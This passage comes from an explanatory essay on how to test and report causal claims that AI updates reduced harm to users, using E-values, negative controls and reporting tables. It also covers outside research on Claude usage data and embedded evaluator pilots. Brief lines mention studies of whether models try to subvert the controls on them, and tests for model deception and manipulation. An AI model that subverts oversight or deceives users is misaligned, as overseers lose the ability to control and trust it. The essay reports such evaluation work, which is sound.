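| Replay plus experiment | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78 | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68 | 0.10 |

The logs more than double A's real advantage. Collecting more of them would not help.

Jin and Syrgkanis tested how much logs add when experimental data are already available. They used 20 models' summaries of news articles, scored from 0 to 1 based on a language model's ratings. They simulated the users' choices and the experiment. The figures below show regret, the average difference in score between the best model for each article and the recommended one.

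| Log records | Randomised ratings | Regret using the experiment alone | Lowest regret using logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

Logs helped when there were only 20 randomised ratings, but with 200 the experiment alone did about as well. The differences are small, and some are noise. For example, the method that ignores the logs should score the same whether there are 2,000 log records or 20,000, but with 20 ratings its regret was 0.0170 in one case and 0.0140 in the other.

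A method that used only the confounded logs also did well in this test, with a regret of 0.0128 or 0.0123. Apparently the simulated confounding seldom changed which model looked best. A company could not assume that confounding among its own users would be as harmless, and it would need an experiment to check.

The theorem also assumes that a model's reply depends only on the stored prompt and the model's own randomness. This is reasonable for a single summary but fails for a long conversation about someone's distress, in which each reply shapes what the person types next. Jin and Syrgkanis exclude such conversations, so their method suits claims about the quality of single responses far better than claims about emotional reliance. Even for single responses, they advise confirming decisions with a live randomised evaluation.

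### When a lab should simply randomise

For a comparison of two model versions, a company can usually skip the elaborate methods and assign the versions at random. The number of cases it needs in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, is roughly

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates of the outcome.

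| Constructed outcome | Old version | New version | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesired response in a sensitive conversation | 20% | 7% | 105 conversations |
| Undesired response in a sensitive conversation | 20% | 14% | 610 conversations |
| User with signs of psychosis or mania, labelled perfectly | 0.07% | 0.035% | 67,000 users |
| The same, with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity | 0.156% flagged | 0.128% flagged | 285,000 users |

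The conversations should come from different people. Even the last figure is tiny for a product with hundreds of millions of weekly users. A company with strong reason to think the new version is safer may not want to withhold it for long, but it could make the comparison during a staged release with random assignment.

Experiments on people's wellbeing are harder to justify. Phang and colleagues argue that users should knowingly opt in to any experiment related to their emotional wellbeing, particularly when researchers are looking for psychological harm. That was one reason they set up a separate trial instead of experimenting on ordinary users. Requiring consent restricts a trial to volunteers and limits what researchers can ask of them. Researchers can ask people to stop using AI for two weeks, but it would be hard to defend assigning a lonely person to two years of heavy use. For effects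 that take that long to appear, analysts will have to keep relying on observational data, and on sensitivity analysis to judge it.

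## Reporting the analysis so that others can judge it

A company can run every analysis described so far on its own records, but outsiders can judge only what it publishes. OpenAI published three percentage reductions for the traffic behind its October 2025 claim. A reader can use them to calculate an E-value for each estimate, but little else.

### A reporting table

The table below lists what a company could include in a usage report or in a system card, the document that describes a model's safety testing. The last column fills in each item from OpenAI's announcement and the accompanying system card addendum.

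| Item | What to report | OpenAI's 65–80% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Causal question | Exposure, comparison, outcome, unit, population and dates | October update vs the version of 15 August; undesired responses. Exact weeks blank; population unclear for self-harm and reliance |
| Counts and rates | Cases and totals in each group | Blank |
| Estimate | Effect with its confidence interval | 65%, 65% and about 80%; intervals blank |
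| Adjustments | Every recorded factor in the analysis | Blank |
| Unmeasured confounders | Each one by name, with its likely direction | Blank |
| E-value or Γ | For the estimate and for the limit nearer to no effect | Blank; readers can calculate 5.2, 5.2 and 9.5 for the estimates |
| Benchmarks | Strength of recorded factors and of known confounders | Blank |
| Negative controls | Results, and the range that counts as null | Blank |
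| Simultaneous changes | Each change, its date and its estimated effect | Rerouting, crisis hotlines and break reminders; effects blank |
| Classifier accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity in each period | Blank, apart from a general warning about false positives |
| Exclusions | Records left out, deleted or expired, by group | Blank |
| Analysis plan | Date of the plan and any departures from it | Blank |

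A blank means only that OpenAI did not publish the item. Estimating a 65% reduction requires estimating a rate for each period, so the company must have had at least some of the missing figures. It warned that its estimates of how common distress is could change as its users' behaviour changes, but did not discuss how such a change might affect the reductions.

Outsiders can sometimes help to supply missing information, for example by looking for a topic unaffected by the update to use as a negative control. OpenAI's addendum gives test scores for both versions on several other topics. On sexually exploitative content, the failure rate fell from 21.5% to 9.0%, so that topic would be a poor control. On extremism, it changed only from 6.7% to 7.5%, which makes extremism a better candidate, although the average could also be stable because larger changes cancelled out.

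### Three recommendations for sensitivity analyses

VanderWeele and Mathur recommend that researchers report an E-value for the confidence interval as well as the estimate, discuss specific unmeasured confounders, and compare the E-value with the known associations of those confounders or of measured ones. These recommendations also suit other sensitivity analyses.

A sensitivity analysis should cover the confidence interval as well as the estimate. Of the 87 papers in Blum and colleagues' survey, 33 gave E-values only for their estimates. With usage data, the interval also has to allow for repeated responses from the same person. Suppose a risk ratio of 0.35 has an interval from 0.29 to 0.43 when all responses are treated as independent. If each user contributed ten responses, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the correct interval would be almost twice as wide on the log scale, from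 0.24 to 0.51. The E-value for the upper limit would fall from 4.1 to 3.3.

A report should name the specific confounders it did not account for. Only 34 of the 87 papers did this. VanderWeele and Mathur want researchers either to state that they adjusted for every known confounder or to discuss the important ones they left out. They add that the data probably can't answer the question if three or four important confounders are known but unmeasured. A company that suspects its user mix, routing and classifier all changed, but has measured none of these changes, would do better to report the fall in undesired responses without claiming a cause.

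**Comparison with known associations.** VanderWeele and Mathur suggest a supplementary table showing each measured factor's association with the outcome. A study with many outcomes could list the three largest for each, or nine in total for OpenAI's three areas. The two also suggest reporting associations with the exposure. In a before-and-after comparison, that means reporting how much more common a trait was in one period than in the other. For example, if a history of distress was 1.5 times as common among users before an update as after it, and tripled the risk of an undesired response, the bias factor would be 1.29. The change in users could then explain at most a 22% fall in that risk.

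### Fixing the analysis in advance

A company can usually measure the same improvement in several reasonable ways. OpenAI published results for self-harm based on traffic, clinicians' ratings and three sets of test conversations, and the reductions range from 44% to 65%. For psychosis and mania, its headline used the traffic figure even though test failures had fallen by more, 89%. But if a company published only its best number each time, readers couldn't tell that it had left out the others.

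Selective reporting can also inflate the E-value. Suppose an update's true risk ratio is 0.80, and a company tries five analyses, each with an independent error of about 0.15 on the log scale. If it reports only the most favourable result, the published ratio will typically be about 0.67, which gives an E-value of 2.3 instead of the 1.8 for the true ratio. Collecting more data would not fix this if the errors came from different biases in the five analyses.

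VanderWeele and Mathur see signs of selective reporting in medical research. The surveyed E-values for confidence limits were somewhat larger than those in another study, which had calculated E-values across whole fields whether or not the original researchers had reported any. This is what one would expect if researchers mainly reported E-values that supported their conclusions, though differences between the fields could also explain it. VanderWeele and Mathur think selective reporting will continue until journals require some form of sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding.

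A written plan limits the choice. Before the release, the company records the causal question, main outcome, classifier version, dates, exclusions, adjustments and benchmarks. It can add the items from Bots and colleagues' checklist for negative controls. The plan has to come first because staff who watch usage figures every day soon learn which measures have improved. Depositing the plan with an outside registry would prove its date without making it public immediately.

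Analysts may still have good reasons to depart from the plan, for example if they find a fault in the classifier. They can then report both the planned and revised results. A plan does not remove confounding, and a company could follow its plan exactly and still make a poor comparison.

Most companies' usage claims never go through a journal, so no editor can require a sensitivity analysis. A company could impose a similar rule on itself by promising to publish the same table after every major release, whatever the results. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for its future models, but this commitment covers only tests before release and not measurements of traffic.

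### Wording the conclusion

A company might describe a robust result like this, using constructed numbers:

> Users with the update received undesired responses 0.40 times as often as similar users still waiting for it (95% interval 0.36 to 0.44). A confounder could explain this difference if it were associated with both the update and undesired responses by risk ratios of 4.4 each. Risk ratios of 4.0 each could move the upper limit of the interval to 1. A confounder as strong as earlier distress, the strongest factor in our records, could raise the ratio to at most 0.47. Both groups had the same routing, safeguards and classifier.

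The last sentence matters as much as the E-values, because a routing rule that applied only to the updated accounts could still make the claim wrong. The 0.47 figure was calculated by assuming that earlier distress is 1.3 times as common in one group as in the other and triples the risk.

The survey of daily AI use and depressive symptoms provides real numbers for a fragile result:

> People who used AI daily had higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms (odds ratio 1.29, 95% interval 1.15 to 1.46). A confounder associated with both daily use and symptoms by risk ratios of about 1.5 each could explain this, and ratios of about 1.35 could make the interval include no difference. We did not measure earlier depression, which could plausibly account for the association, so we do not conclude that AI use causes symptoms.

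Some data cannot settle the question in either direction. With the constructed figures for a psychosis classifier, an honest account would be:

> The share of users flagged for possible psychosis or mania fell from 0.156% to 0.128%. A rise of 0.03 percentage points in the classifier's specificity would produce the same fall. Our checks of 10,000 users in each period could not detect so small a change, so we do not know whether symptoms became rarer.

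A true statement about an E-value can still mislead. Suppose a company launched a routing rule and a new model on the same day, then wrote:

> Undesired responses fell by 65%, and the E-value of 5.2 shows that confounding is unlikely to explain the fall.

The number is correct, but it doesn't apply to something that was absent before the release and present for everyone after it. The company should instead write:

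> Undesired responses fell by 65% after we introduced a new model and a new routing rule. The rule could explain the whole fall if it reduced undesired responses by 65% on its own. We have not measured the rule's effect separately, so we cannot say how much the model contributed.

### What a company can release without releasing conversations

Most of the checks in a sensitivity analysis need only summary figures.

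| What the company releases | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| A percentage reduction | Calculate an E-value for the estimate |
| Its confidence interval | Calculate an E-value for the limit |
| Counts in each group | Recalculate the estimate and interval; with the number of missing records, find worst-case bounds |
| Counts by recorded characteristics | Adjust for those characteristics |
| The two counts of discordant pairs | Compute Rosenbaum bounds |
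| A regression's t-statistic and degrees of freedom | Calculate the robustness value |
| Covariate associations with exposure and outcome | Benchmark a suspected confounder |
| Weekly rates for updated and waiting groups | Check earlier trends and estimate a breakdown value |
| Counts for a negative control | Look for shared bias and try a correction |
| Human checks of labels from each period | Correct the rates for classifier errors |
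| The classifier's prompt and model version | Test the classifier on public conversations |
| The analysis code | Look for mistakes and rerun the analysis on artificial data |

Even a small table can change a conclusion. Suppose a company publishes these counts, having judged severity from the user's first message, before the model replied:

| Constructed data | Undesired responses before the update | Undesired responses after the update |
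|---|---|---|
| Severe conversations | 120 of 400 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Mild conversations | 30 of 600 (5%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| All conversations | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) |

The overall failure rate fell by 57%, but severe conversations also became half as common. Without reading any conversations, an outsider can adjust for this by applying the later failure rates to the earlier mix, which gives 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 3%, or 9.8%. With the same mix in both periods, the reduction is only 35%.

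Outcomes on a scale need slightly more detail. PHQ-9 depression scores, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 27, so the difference between two matched people is a whole number from −27 to 27. A count of the pairs at each difference is enough to run Wilcoxon's test and calculate its Rosenbaum bounds. The company could combine the largest differences, which few pairs will have, but the answer would be slightly less exact.

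Releasing a classifier's prompt carries a different risk, since it might show people how to avoid detection. If so, the company could give the prompt to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the classifier's accuracy. A prompt is also of limited use on its own, because it can produce different labels with a different model.

### Outside research on Claude conversations

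In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of usage data from its chatbot Claude. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

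The researchers wrote questions about the conversations, and Claude answered them for each conversation through a tool called Anthropic Insights. The researchers received only the resulting categories and their sizes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company ran the analyses on its own servers, and its staff reviewed every group of open-ended answers before sharing it. The staff altered or removed groups covering 3% to 4.3% of conversations in each study, mostly to avoid revealing how people had got around safeguards. The agreements let Anthropic review the write-ups for accuracy but not block unfavourable findings. Anthropic has published the data the researchers received.

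METR's study comes closest to testing a claim about a model release. Anthropic chose a sampling period that included the launch of a new Claude model, so METR could compare conversations from before and after the launch. Early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. The study compares Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI to how long they actually took. METR found that such estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study. But the sample includes only consumers who let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, and they may differ from other programmers.

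The Oxford group found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, and to be more positive when Claude was warm. These are associations, and either side of a conversation could be influencing the other. Claude also judged both the users' feelings and its own behaviour from the same text, so an error affecting both judgements could make the two appear more closely related than they are.

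Several features of the programme limit what it can establish about harm:

- Each study uses its own random sample, and the programme does not support research that follows people over time. It therefore can't show whether heavy use comes before loneliness.
- Researchers never see individual records, so they can't match users themselves. They could calculate E-values from tallies, or Rosenbaum bounds if Anthropic did the matching and supplied the pair counts.
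- Anthropic's published accuracy checks concern the topics of conversations. They do not cover judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.
- The tool's instructions encourage it to describe harmful behaviour clearly, and Claude tends to find a problem when asked for one. Anthropic strongly advises against using the open-ended groups to measure how common harms are, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

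Badly worded questions are also hard to detect when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic had the researchers test their questions on the public WildChat conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions for this reason.

Anthropic chose groups it already knew for the pilot. It has since invited other researchers to register their interest, but it had not decided how far to expand the programme when it published the results in August.

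### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now have much deeper access to AI companies, but for other purposes. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team to assess the company's safety practices and the risks from its models. This work is separate from METR's study of Claude conversations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research.

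In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying the initial work concerns models "during training and internal use". METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Goodfire is to study models' internal workings during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation of whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

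None of the assessments announced at either company is meant to check a claim like OpenAI's 65–80% reduction. The one closest to the subject of user harm is a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms, which include access to selected models, tests, and transcripts from training and testing. The review might show whether the tests detect manipulation, but not whether manipulation became rarer in public use.

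OpenAI's chief executive offered "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

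### Cost, privacy and false reassurance

The objection that this takes too many resources is strongest for custom studies. Anthropic found its pilot slow and resource-intensive, partly because every dataset needed legal and privacy review. Most of the reporting table takes much less work, since a company needs the counts, dates and exclusions for its own analysis. Checking labels takes longer. If two reviewers each spent five minutes on 1,000 conversations from each of two periods, the total would be about 330 hours. That is modest for a claim about a product with hundreds of millions of users, but excessive for every figure in a usage report. A company could reserve the full table for public claims that a product caused a benefit or did no harm.

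Privacy is a serious reason to withhold conversations but a weaker one to withhold totals. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in computing credits to identify people from the groups in its pilot data. The team could not identify anyone, though it did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. That result is encouraging for broad categories of conversation but does not show that a table of suicidal users by age, country and date would be safe to publish.

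Readers can sometimes work out a small count that a company has withheld. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Broader categories and rounding reduce this risk. Rounding to the nearest ten would not change the 130 and 70 discordant pairs in the memory example, but it would turn a fall from 20 cases to 7 (65%) into a fall from 20 to 10 (50%). For outcomes that rare, a company could publish an interval and an E-value calculated from the exact counts. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum size of its groups substantially, which will protect users better but hide more of the rare outcomes that matter most for safety.

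False reassurance is harder to prevent. A long table of statistics can make a weak claim look careful, and many researchers in Blum and colleagues' survey dismissed confounding whether their E-values were high or low. VanderWeele and Mathur reply that almost any quantitative tool can be misused, and that this is a reason for better reporting standards. Following their recommendations would expose some weak claims, such as those with an E-value of 1 for the confidence limit. It also helps if the company marks empty rows "not measured" instead of deleting them.

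Outside evaluations can also create false reassurance if readers assume the evaluators checked more than they did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about research speed, saying the information could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

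A reporting table has a similar weakness, because readers have to trust the company's figures. Independent collections such as the AI Observatory avoid that dependence but are too small for rare outcomes. As a practical compromise, an evaluator already working inside a company could check a few rows, for example by drawing a random sample from each period, running the same fixed classifier on both samples and comparing the results with the published rates. The company would have to extend the evaluator's remit to usage data, but would not have to release any conversations.
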